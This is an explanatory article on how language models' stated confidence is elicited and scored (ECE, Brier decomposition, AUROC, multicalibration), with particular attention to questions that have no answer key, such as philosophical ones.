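# Calibration of language models on factual, unanswerable and philosophical questions

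## What it means for a language model to be confident and calibrated

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer questions. When users ask one how sure it is, it usually gives a number ("about 70%") or a hedge ("probably"). Confidence is the probability that a model gives, in any form, that an answer or claim is correct. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the model is right. When a well-calibrated model gives 80% to each of many claims, 80% of them are true. Users rely on a model's stated confidence when deciding whether to check an answer. Researchers also want to know whether well-calibrated confidence reflects anything the model represents about its own knowledge.

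Suppose a user asks a model three questions. What is the capital of Australia? What colour was a certain newspaper kiosk in Lisbon on 3 March 2019? Are there moral facts, meaning truths about right and wrong that don't depend on what anyone thinks? The model answers "Canberra", "green" and "yes", and says each time that it is 70% sure.

Anyone can check the first answer in an atlas. One correct answer doesn't show that 70% was the right level of confidence, since claims made at 70% should be wrong three times in ten, but a researcher can ask about two hundred capitals and count how many of the answers given at 70% are correct. The atlas serves as an answer key, an accepted record of the correct answers. The kiosk's owner may remember its colour that day, or a dated photograph could show it, so someone with access to such evidence could build a key for many similar questions and count in the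 same way, even though the model had no means of learning the answers. Nobody has a key for the question about moral facts. Philosophers disagree about the answer and about what would count as finding out, so nobody can check the model's 70% by counting correct answers.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model that answers a hundred questions about capitals with 70% confidence each time, and gets 70 right, is perfectly calibrated on those questions. But its confidence can't help a user decide which answers to check, because it is the same for right and wrong answers. Suppose a second model also gets 70 right, but gives 95% on each right answer and 90% on each wrong one. It is badly overconfident, since its average confidence is 93.5% and its accuracy is 70%, yet a user who learned to distrust anything below 95% would catch every error. The second model's confidence separates right answers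 from wrong ones, a property called discrimination, which the first model lacks. Researchers have scores for calibration, for discrimination and for mixtures of the two, and the next section gives their formulas.

### Four ways to obtain a confidence

The direct way to gauge a model's confidence is to ask for a number. One prompt in *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) requests a short answer with a percentage, and another shows the model its previous answer and asks how confident it is, from 0 to 100%. The reply reads as the probability that the answer is correct, but the model generates its digits as it generates all text, by drawing each piece from a set of weighted options. Asking again may therefore produce a different number, as Keeling and Street point out in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024). A reply of 95 shows that the model drew a 9 and then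 a 5, but not how probable those digits were or which others were almost as likely. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes to recover this information by averaging over the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities.

Models also state confidence in writing through hedging words, which someone must translate into probabilities. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) examines the numbers that models attach to these words. It also describes earlier work in which the translation looked broadly human but shifted with the model's prior beliefs about the statement. Tone matters too, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method that counts both explicit markers, such as "I'm not sure", and implicit ones, such as supporting detail or a mention of the speaker's expertise. In *Epistemic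 Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) trained a scorer of assertive language on 800 human-rated texts and applied it to GPT-4's explanations of its verdicts on political claims. The explanations' assertiveness had little relation to a separate estimate of the model's certainty, so a reader could not have inferred that certainty from how assertive the explanations were.

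A researcher with access to a model's workings can estimate its confidence from token probability, the probability the model assigns to the next token (a word or part of a word). The researcher can use the probability of the answer itself, or ask the model whether a claim is true and use the probability of "True". Both methods give the probability of a string of text, whereas confidence is about a claim. Keeling and Street illustrate the difficulty with the question of whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. A model can affirm this with "Yes", "sure" or "absolutely", so the probability of "Yes" alone is too low. Adding the probabilities of the synonyms helps, but "probably" also has a share. Nobody has a rule for combining 70% on "Yes" with 12% on "probably", because the 12% is the probability that the model will express a probability. Rewording the question also changes the numbers.

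Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much the text before an answer affects its token score. They took answers from five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (versions of Llama, Mistral, Ministral and Qwen) and changed only the text before each answer. The average token score was 0.149 when the answers followed a bare question and 0.732 when they followed the prompt that had originally produced them. The ranking also improved, with the chance that a right answer outscored a wrong one rising from 0.568 to 0.757, where 0.5 is guessing. A token probability is thus the probability of certain words given the text before them, and how well it estimates the probability of being correct has to be tested each time.

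The last method, sampling agreement, needs no access to the model's internals. It involves asking the same question many times and measuring the share of answers with the same meaning. If a model names Fincher in 95 of 100 tries, its agreement is 95%; if it names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 and Quentin Tarantino 25, its agreement is 40%. Strictly, this is the probability that the model would give that answer again. Under the scheme in *Decoding Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025), five wrong answers of "Mars" in a row count as 100% confidence, and five different planets count as 20%. The user can also raise the agreement by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most likely words. Near zero, almost any model repeats itself. Keeling and Street suggest leaving the temperature at its training value, and add that even then nobody has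 explained why the spread of answers should reveal a degree of belief. The spread does seem to carry information, though. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models, which have learned only to predict text, are remarkably well calibrated when confidence is measured by sampling agreement.

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study by the AI company Anthropic. The models it tested were mainly base models with at most 52 billion parameters, so its numbers are out of date, but researchers still use the two signals it introduced. The first, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to a given answer being true. The model answers a question, then is shown the question and its answer and asked to choose between "(A) True" and "(B) False". The researcher reads the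 token probability of "(A)". Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was near 50% for typical answers. When the prompt included examples and several of the model's other attempts at the question, P(True) distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better.

The second signal, P(IK), is the probability that "I know" the answer, estimated from the question alone. Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each trivia question 30 times, then trained an added output to predict the share of correct answers. For a wrong answer to an easy question, P(True) can be low while P(IK) stays high.

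### Sorting the questions

Whether a confident answer is a mistake depends on the kind of question.

| Kind of question | Example | What could confirm or refute an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Known answer | What is the capital of Australia? | A reference work |
| Answer known, but not to this model | Which US state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013? | A reference work whose content the model has not retained |
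| Unknowable | What colour was that kiosk on that day? | A witness or a dated photograph |
| Not yet resolved | Is this open conjecture true? | A proof, or the passage of time |
| False premise or missing information | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? How long is the drive? | Nothing; the right reply corrects the premise or asks for the missing detail |
| Philosophical | Are there moral facts? | No agreed method |

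The second row depends on the model and the prompt. The 52-billion-parameter model of Kadavath and colleagues had a P(IK) of 18% on the rodeo question, which rose to 78% when they put an encyclopedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. No such article exists for the kiosk. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) has 50 multiple-choice questions like the kiosk one, which nobody can answer without prior access to specific objects or events. Its first author checked the answers against primary sources. With four options and no access, the sensible confidence is 25% for each. A model that gave 25% every time would be well calibrated but have no discrimination, because its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers.

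An unanswerable question is one that should not get a direct answer, because information is missing, a premise is false or nobody knows. Datasets define this class differently. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) adds questions that a formal rule proves have no answer, such as dividing by zero. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that one does not know, and counts it as the desirable response when no documented, commonly agreed answer exists. *UQ* (2025), a collection of unsolved questions, instructs a judge model to reject any answer that merely calls the question an open problem, so the same honest reply could get full marks on *AbstentionBench* and none on *UQ*.

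This problem is worst for philosophical questions. The SelfAware dataset, from *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023), began with 2,858 questions from websites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that three annotators all judged unanswerable. According to *CtrlA* (2024), the dataset groups philosophical questions with purely subjective ones and with questions that have too many variables. A model that defends a view about free will therefore fails, even though defending such views is a normal part of philosophy. SelfAware can show whether a model hedges where three annotators would, but this falls well short of showing that its confidence in a philosophical claim is correct.

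Even within a single test, a model's doubt about whether its answer is right differs from doubt about whether the question should be answered at all. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters on SelfAware and found that token probability separated right answers from wrong ones, but barely separated wrong answers to answerable questions from answers to questions the model should have declined.

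### Not knowing and chance

Researchers call uncertainty from chance aleatoric and uncertainty from lack of knowledge epistemic. Uncertainty about a coin that someone will toss tomorrow is aleatoric, so heads deserves 50% and further study can't improve that estimate. If the coin has already landed and is hidden under a cup, heads still deserves 50%, but the uncertainty is epistemic because lifting the cup would remove it. The model's uncertainty about the kiosk's colour is also epistemic, since the colour is fixed and the model has not seen it.

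Language adds another kind of chance, because a writer can continue most sentences in several acceptable ways. A model asked ten times for a prime number may give seven different correct answers. Agreement between samples is then low even though the model isn't missing any knowledge. A model can also appear to know an answer when it is guessing. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number (one with divisors besides 1 and itself) between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three times in four, so it would appear to know the answer with a probability of 0.75.

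In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) tried to separate uncertainty due to lack of knowledge from uncertainty due to chance in ordinary text. They used a much larger model as a proxy for the truth. If the small model is uncertain about the next token and the large one is not, the small one presumably lacks knowledge. They found that a simple classifier could predict from the small model's internal activity where the large model would be more confident. The method can't detect gaps in knowledge that both models share. For example, if neither model had information about the colour of a particular kiosk, the method would attribute the uncertainty to chance.

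### Two readings of a sensible-looking number

Suppose the model now improves on its first answers, giving 99% for Canberra, 10% for the green kiosk and 60% for moral facts, and gives similar figures a week later. One interpretation is that the model is reporting an epistemic state, meaning whatever it represents about the truth of a claim or its own chance of being right. An epistemic state in this sense requires less than a belief does, and whether models have degrees of belief is a separate dispute. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) distinguishes between a number that only reflects how probable the answer's tokens were, which would add nothing to token probability, and one based on a new evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

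On the other reading, the numbers are a learned style of expressing confidence that does not vary with the model's epistemic state. People write firmly about capitals and tentatively about metaethics, and a model trained on their writing can do the same without representing anything about the answer. The questions themselves contain many cues. Wagner gave a simple classifier only the words of the SelfAware questions, with no language model involved, and it correctly picked out the unanswerable question from a pair 87% of the time. Good calibration does not rule out this reading. Keeling and Street quote a 2022 warning from Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person.

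The readings predict different results when the question changes. If an obscure province replaces Australia in the same sentence, confidence that reflects an epistemic state should fall wherever the model does not know the capital, while confidence that reflects a style tied to the question's form should stay near 99%. Rewording the moral question as a pub quiz question with the same meaning should change the style but not the epistemic state. Adding a relevant document, but not an unrelated one, should raise confidence that depends on what the model can find out.

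A model's confidence might track how difficult a question is for people in general, in which case it would be low on obscure questions even when the model knew the answers. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by comparing two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. They measured P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer. On questions that only the first model got right, P(IK) averaged 46% for the first model and 41% for the second. On questions that only the second got right, it averaged 48% for the second and 41% for the first. Each model's P(IK) therefore reflected something specific to that model, but the difference was only about six points. The models were also trained specifically to produce P(IK), which is not true of an ordinary statement such as "70% sure".

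That comparison cannot be repeated for moral facts, because there is no count of right answers. Kadavath and colleagues also concede that their analysis does not distinguish "the truth" from "what humans say", and a confidence of 60% might be a fair estimate of how many philosophers would agree. One can still test whether the number reports a single state by asking about the opposite claim. If it does, a model that gives 60% to "there are moral facts" should give 40% to "there are no moral facts". A model that habitually sounds moderately favourable to whatever the user proposes would give 60% to both. Passing this test would not fully rule out that the number is only a learned way of speaking, because a model can also learn that the two numbers should add up to 100.

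## What calibration scores can and cannot show

Every calibration score compares a model's confidence with an answer key. Suppose a researcher has n answers from a model. Let pᵢ be the confidence in answer i, as a number from 0 to 1, and let yᵢ be the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The simplest score is the calibration gap, the mean confidence minus the accuracy:

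calibration gap = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

A positive gap between average stated confidence and accuracy means the model is overconfident on average. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%, a gap of 9 points. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law-school entrance test and mostly underconfident on science trivia, and these errors partly cancel in the average. A model whose confidence was 20 points too high on half its answers and 20 points too low on the other half would have a gap of zero.

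### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and compare confidence with accuracy inside each bin, so that such errors don't cancel. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) made this comparison for 85 forecasts of rain. It rained 7% of the time when the forecast probability was below 20%, and half the time when it was 80% or more. The forecasts carried information, since rain was more frequent when the forecaster gave it a higher probability, but the high ones were much too high.

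A reliability diagram is a plot of such a table, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical one. The points of a perfectly calibrated model lie on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/n) |cₖ − fₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, cₖ is their mean confidence and fₖ is the share that are right. Taking the absolute value stops errors in different bins from cancelling, but it also removes the distinction between overconfidence and underconfidence. Michael and colleagues therefore also report the calibration gap.

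Errors can still cancel inside a single bin. For example, a model might give 60% confidence on every question in a test split equally between two categories, and be right on 90% of one category and 30% of the other. All its answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 60%. Its ECE is therefore 0, although its confidence is 30 points off in each category.

### Proper scoring rules

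Brier's paper dealt with a problem of incentives. Weather forecasters who knew how their office would score them could do better by "hedging", which meant forecasting something other than what they expected. He proposed a score that would remove the temptation. Its modern form for right and wrong answers is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

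The Brier score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Brier's original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are twice as large as those of today's version and run from 0 to 2.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting anything other than the probability they hold. It is strictly proper if every other report makes the expected score worse. The proof for the Brier score takes a few lines. Suppose a forecaster gives a claim probability q and reports p. With probability q the claim is true and the squared error is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q it is false and the squared error is p². So

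expected score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster's report, p, does not affect q(1 − q). The other term, (p − q)², is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so honest reporting gives the lowest expected score.

Without the square, the score would be the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, and its expected value would be q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + p(1 − 2q). When q is above one half, this falls as p rises, so a forecaster who was 60% sure would do best by reporting 100%.

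The logarithmic score is also strictly proper:

logarithmic score = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Setting the derivative of the expected logarithmic score to zero again gives p = q. The logarithmic score penalises confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong answer at 99% adds 0.98 to the Brier sum and 4.6 to the logarithmic sum. At 99.9% the figures are 0.998 and 6.9, and at 100% the logarithmic penalty is infinite. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100% on 68.4% of the questions in three test sets and was right on only 79% of those. Its average logarithmic score would be infinite unless someone replaced 100% with a slightly lower number, and the result would then depend heavily on the number chosen.

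The proof that a scoring rule is proper assumes that the forecaster has a probability q, so it can't show that a language model has one. The algebra is the same if q is how often the model is right on questions of a certain kind, so a model with only a learned style of expressing confidence could also score well.

### Splitting the Brier score

In the two-category test, the model that always reports 60% confidence has a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Another model gives the same answers but reports 90% in the easy category and 30% in the hard one. It scores 0.09 on the easy questions and 0.21 on the hard ones, for an average of 0.15. The two models have different Brier scores even though both have an ECE of 0.

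The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 where such differences come from. As *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains, the score is a combination of three non-negative quantities. Put all answers with the same confidence pₖ into one group, let fₖ be the share of right answers in that group, and let f be the overall accuracy. Then

Brier score = Σₖ (nₖ/n)(pₖ − fₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/n)(fₖ − f)² + f(1 − f)

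The derivation uses the algebra from the previous proof. Within a group, the mean squared error is (pₖ − fₖ)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ). Averaging fₖ(1 − fₖ) over the groups gives f(1 − f) minus the spread of the group accuracies around f.

- Reliability, Σₖ (nₖ/n)(pₖ − fₖ)², is the squared calibration error. In spite of the name, lower is better.
- Resolution, Σₖ (nₖ/n)(fₖ − f)², is how much accuracy varies between confidence levels. Higher is better.
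- Uncertainty, f(1 − f), depends only on the overall accuracy. It is largest, at 0.25, when half the answers are right.

Both models in the two-category test have a reliability of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.24. The model that always gives 60% has a resolution of 0. The one that gives 90% and 30% has a resolution of 0.3² = 0.09, so its score is 0.24 − 0.09 = 0.15. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended this decomposition to strictly proper scores in general, including the logarithmic score.

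Because the Brier score includes an uncertainty term, a low score does not prove that a model is well calibrated. Suppose model A is right 90% of the time and always gives 80% confidence. Its score is 0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.10. Model B is right 60% of the time and always gives 60%, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its score is 0.24. Model A gets the better score despite being miscalibrated because it answers more questions correctly. If it had always given 90%, it would have scored 0.09, which is its uncertainty term. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* suggests that useful forecasts should score below their own uncertainty term. By that standard, neither model's confidence is useful.

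Published comparisons sometimes treat a lower Brier score as better calibration, although the score also depends on accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie at 0.103 on its test, but Gemini's smoothed calibration error, a measure explained below, is about twice Claude's (0.115 against 0.059). Gemini also answered correctly more often (82.7% against 76.0%).

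### Measuring discrimination

The most common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a right answer chosen at random has higher confidence than a wrong answer chosen at random, with ties counting as half. For R right and W wrong answers,

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / (R × W)

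An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, while constant or random confidence gives 0.5. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all leaves it unchanged.

Resolution is similar but ignores direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that a forecaster whose predictions are always the exact opposite of what happens has the highest possible resolution. A model that gave 0% to all its right answers and 100% to all its wrong ones would separate them perfectly, but its AUROC would be 0 and its Brier score 1.

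Anyone who noticed the inversion could reverse the numbers, which is why meteorologists treat reliability and resolution differently. According to a verification guide by Zhu and Ebert, a statistical correction can always repair reliability but can never improve resolution. The previous section described a model that gave 95% to each of its 70 right answers and 90% to each of its 30 wrong ones. Its Brier score is 0.245, slightly worse than the 0.21 of a model that gives 70% every time. If a user replaces 95% with 100% and 90% with 0%, the score falls to 0, but no replacement can improve the score of the model that always gives 70%. In practice the correction comes from a limited sample, and according to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, a decomposition calculated from such a sample makes the score attainable by correction look better than it is.

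*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) applies the decomposition to real confidences. It compares three ways of measuring confidence on 842 factual, arithmetic and mathematical questions, using Qwen2.5 models of at most 7 billion parameters that were right 28% of the time. One measure was stated confidence, for which the models chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea" and the researchers converted the labels to probabilities. Another came from an internal classifier, a simple program trained on the model's activity from before it began to answer.

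| Source of confidence | ECE (lower is better) | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal classifier | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had half the ECE of sampling agreement, but also half the resolution and the worst Brier score. A study that reported only ECE would have ranked it first. Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to the models' overall accuracy, much as a forecaster can look well calibrated by predicting the historical average every day.

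Training can produce the same pattern. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that included a Brier penalty. Its ECE fell because the model shifted its stated confidence among a few frequently used numbers until the average roughly matched its accuracy. Its AUROC did not rise, so its confidence was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

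### How the bins affect the result

ECE changes with the bins even when the answers and confidences stay the same. The model that gave 95% to right answers and 90% to wrong ones has an ECE of 23.5 points if both confidences fall into a single bin from 90% to 100%, and 30.5 points if a bin boundary separates them. Splitting a bin never lowers ECE, because errors that cancelled inside the larger bin now count separately.

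The choice of bins matters especially for language models because they use so few confidence values. Dai and Wang had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 different values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, ECE was 0.082 with 10 bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. It fell to 0.051 with 10 bins that each held about the same number of answers. The same replies thus gave ECEs that differed by a factor of two, so a difference in ECE between two papers may come from their choice of bins.

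Michael and colleagues add an eleventh bin for confidence of exactly 100%, so that claims of complete certainty aren't grouped with answers at 92%. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECE-sweep, which chooses the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next.

Smoothed ECE, described in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), does not use bins. It calculates the difference between outcome and confidence for each answer, then averages these differences over answers with similar confidence, using a bell curve to give closer answers more weight. The score is the average size of the smoothed differences. The width of the bell curve determines which answers count as similar, and the width is set equal to the resulting score, which a short search can find.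 Because there are no bin boundaries, small changes in confidence have small effects on the score.

Smoothing only partly solves the problem. A wide smoothing range still lets opposite errors cancel, and a narrow one leaves few answers to average. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) analyses a related method that adds random noise to the confidences, and finds that someone still has to choose the amount of noise, much like the width of the range. Smoothing also doesn't show discrimination. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that smoothed plots made two correction methods hard to compare because they left out sharpness, a quantity close to resolution.

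### How many questions, and which ones

With few questions, luck alone can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. If a model answers 50 questions and its true accuracy is 25%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 50), or about 6 points. A perfectly calibrated model that states 25% confidence every time could easily get 19% or 31% right, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 13% to 37%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. Asking the same 50 questions repeatedly averages out the randomness in the model's replies, but not the luck in which questions the researcher chose.

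Chance deviations in either direction also increase ECE. If 50 answers are spread evenly over ten bins, each bin has only five. In a bin where confidence is 50%, accuracy will differ from 50% by an average of 19 points even if the model is perfectly calibrated. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) therefore includes a version of ECE that sets the number of bins to the cube root of the number of answers, rounded down. That gives three bins for 50 answers and ten for 1,000.

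Michael and colleagues avoided much of this noise with a test called LifeEval. The test gives a model a person's sex and a minimum age. The model predicts the age at death and gives a probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability for each range, so the researchers could compare the model's confidence with that probability instead of with one person's age at death, but few subjects have such tables.

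Adding questions to a test doesn't help if the mix of questions is unrepresentative. The model that always gives 60% is perfectly calibrated when the two categories are equally common. If three quarters of the questions come from the easy category, the same model has an accuracy of 75% and looks underconfident by 15 points. If three quarters come from the hard one, its accuracy is 45% and it looks overconfident by 15 points. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that on tests where accuracy is high, a model can have a deceptively low ECE just by always being highly confident.

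AUROC also depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. The model that gives 90% confidence to easy questions and 30% to hard ones has an AUROC of 0.81 on the combined test. Within either category, it gives every answer the same confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5. All of its discrimination comes from distinguishing easy questions from hard ones, which it could do from the wording of the question without evaluating the answer.

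### Calibration within each category

A stronger requirement is that confidence should match accuracy in each category separately. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a model that answers questions about US state capitals and supplies citations for theorems in functional analysis. The model could be calibrated overall but underconfident about the capitals and overconfident about the citations, so a mathematician who relied on its confidence scores would trust the citations too much.

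The stronger property is called multicalibration. A model is multicalibrated if, within every group on a chosen list of question groups, the share of correct answers at each confidence level equals that level. The groups may overlap, so one question can be medical, multiple-choice and long. If a model is calibrated within categories that together cover the test, it is also calibrated overall. For example, if 70% of the answers given at 70% confidence are right in every category, then 70% are right in any mixture of the categories. The two-category test shows that a model can be calibrated overall without being calibrated within each category.

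Multicalibration becomes a stricter requirement as more groups are added. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) points out that if every question has its own group, a multicalibrated model must give the exact probability of being right on each one. Checking also requires more answers, since each combination of group and confidence level needs enough of them to show how often the model is right.

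Wang, Luo and colleagues compared their trained Qwen3-8B on two mathematics tests of different difficulty. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder test but mean confidence was only 9.7% lower, so the model could not have been calibrated on both. A good calibration score on trivia is therefore weak evidence that a model is calibrated on other subjects. If a test had 1,000 trivia questions and 50 philosophical ones, with an answer key for all of them, the model's confidence on the philosophical questions could be very wrong and the overall score would hardly change.

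### From a set of answers to a single answer

Calibration is a property of a set of answers, though a user usually wants to know about one. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) defined it over a long run of forecasts, so a good calibration score cannot show that the probability given for any one forecast is right.

The frequency assigned to an answer depends on which group it is placed in, and every answer belongs to many groups. Suppose a model is right on 97% of questions about capitals, 90% of questions about Australia, and 60% of questions about countries whose capital is not the largest city. The answer "Canberra" belongs to all three groups, and all three frequencies are correct. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference-class problem. Narrowing the group doesn't solve it, because the narrowest group contains only this answer, and its frequency is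 0% or 100%. For the claim that there are moral facts, even the candidate groups are open to dispute. It could be counted among claims in metaethics, claims that something exists, or everything to which the model assigns 60% confidence.

*The calibration question* (1984) concludes that long-run frequencies are irrelevant to evaluating the probability of any particular event, and treats calibration as a feature of a person's whole body of opinion. Most users would not go that far. If a model stated 80% confidence on a thousand similar questions and was right on 80% of them, that is a good reason to be about 80% confident in its next such answer. But this reasoning depends on judging the questions to be similar, and that judgement cannot come from a score.

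Dawid also proved that a coherent forecaster, one whose probabilities obey the rules of probability, must expect to be well calibrated. He considered this result destructive to the theory of coherence, because such a forecaster cannot doubt their own calibration. The theorem does not guarantee that the forecaster is actually calibrated, and it assumes that they learn each outcome before making the next forecast.

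### Why every score needs an answer key

On philosophical questions, we never learn which answers are correct, so the scores in this section cannot be calculated. Every formula contains the outcome yᵢ or a frequency calculated from it, and AUROC requires both answers known to be right and answers known to be wrong. If a model gives 60% to the claim that there are moral facts, its squared error is 0.16 if there are and 0.36 if there are not. Adding more questions doesn't help. For 100 philosophical claims at 60% each, the calibration gap could be anything from −40 points, if all the claims are true, to +60, if none are.

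Methods for assessing calibration without an answer key use a substitute for it. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) shows how to estimate ECE when the only labels are expert judgements such as "likely pneumonia". The method converts each phrase into a probability and uses that in place of the outcome. This makes sense because the patient either has pneumonia or does not, and other evidence can show how far to trust radiologists. Applied to philosophers' judgements, the same calculation would measure agreement with philosophers. Even *Calibration without Ground Truth* evaluates its results using ECE and Brier scores on questions with known answers. Researchers can check without an answer key whether a model's probabilities are coherent, but coherent probabilities can still be far from the truth.

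## Experiments on questions with known answers

When the answers are known, researchers can change one feature of a question, such as its difficulty or who is supposed to have answered it, and check whether a model's confidence changes when it should. Michael and colleagues, who found the average confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79% reported in the previous section, studied difficulty. They preregistered the study, committing to a set of analyses in advance.

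### Eleven models and six sets of questions

The models date from 2024 and 2025. The researchers classed five as reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. They classed the other six as chat models: DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

In most prompts, the researchers told the model to reason briefly, choose an answer and give an honest probability, from 0 to 1, that the answer was correct. On multiple-choice questions, the model gave a probability for every option, and the researchers rescaled these if they did not add up to 1. The option with the highest probability counted as the model's answer. For the HaluEval set, the researchers instead supplied an answer, told the model that it was the model's own, and asked only for its confidence.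 About half of the supplied answers were false.

The researchers discarded replies they could not parse, along with 54 in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe". They then kept only the questions that all 11 models had answered in a usable form, which cut the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. The results therefore leave out some of the models' plainest expressions of doubt, and the logic puzzle results rest on few questions.

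| Question set | Task | Questions kept | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Judge a supplied answer | 1,790 | 69% | 52% |
| LifeEval | Predict an age at death | 751 | 61% | 53% |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law-school entrance test | 86 | 84% | 59% |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 2,503 | 92% | 82% |
| SAT-EN | Questions about a reading passage | 173 | 82% | 94% |
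| SciQ | Science trivia | 995 | 91% | 96% |

Each row averages the 11 models. The models were overconfident on the four sets with the lowest accuracy and underconfident on the two with the highest. The mean of the six rows is 80% confidence and 73% accuracy, or 81% and 72% if the sets are weighted by size. Michael and colleagues do not explain how they pooled the results to reach 88% and 79%, but confidence exceeds accuracy by 7 to 9 points in all three calculations.

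The average for the logic puzzles combines two different groups of models. Four models (DeepSeek-R1, o3 and both Geminis) solved at least 95% of the puzzles. The other seven solved between 29% and 45%, though their average confidence ranged from 64% to 90%. Llama 3.1 70B was 90% confident and right 38% of the time, whereas o3 was 82% confident and right 97% of the time, so choosing the more confident of the two would have meant choosing the less accurate one. Llama was overconfident on puzzles it found hard, while o3 found the same puzzles easy and was underconfident.

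Michael and colleagues also compared stated confidence with token probability for GPT-4o and the two Llamas. Stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE in most cases. But the comparison is unfair to token probability, as they acknowledge. A model that has just written "therefore the answer should be C" will give the letter C a very high probability whether or not its reasoning was sound.

### Why noise produces the hard-easy effect

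The hard-easy effect, which psychologists described in people in the 1970s, is overconfidence on hard tasks combined with underconfidence on easy ones. Some researchers attribute human overconfidence to motives, such as the wish to think well of oneself. Michael and colleagues favour a simpler explanation, that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so changes less than accuracy does when a task gets harder.

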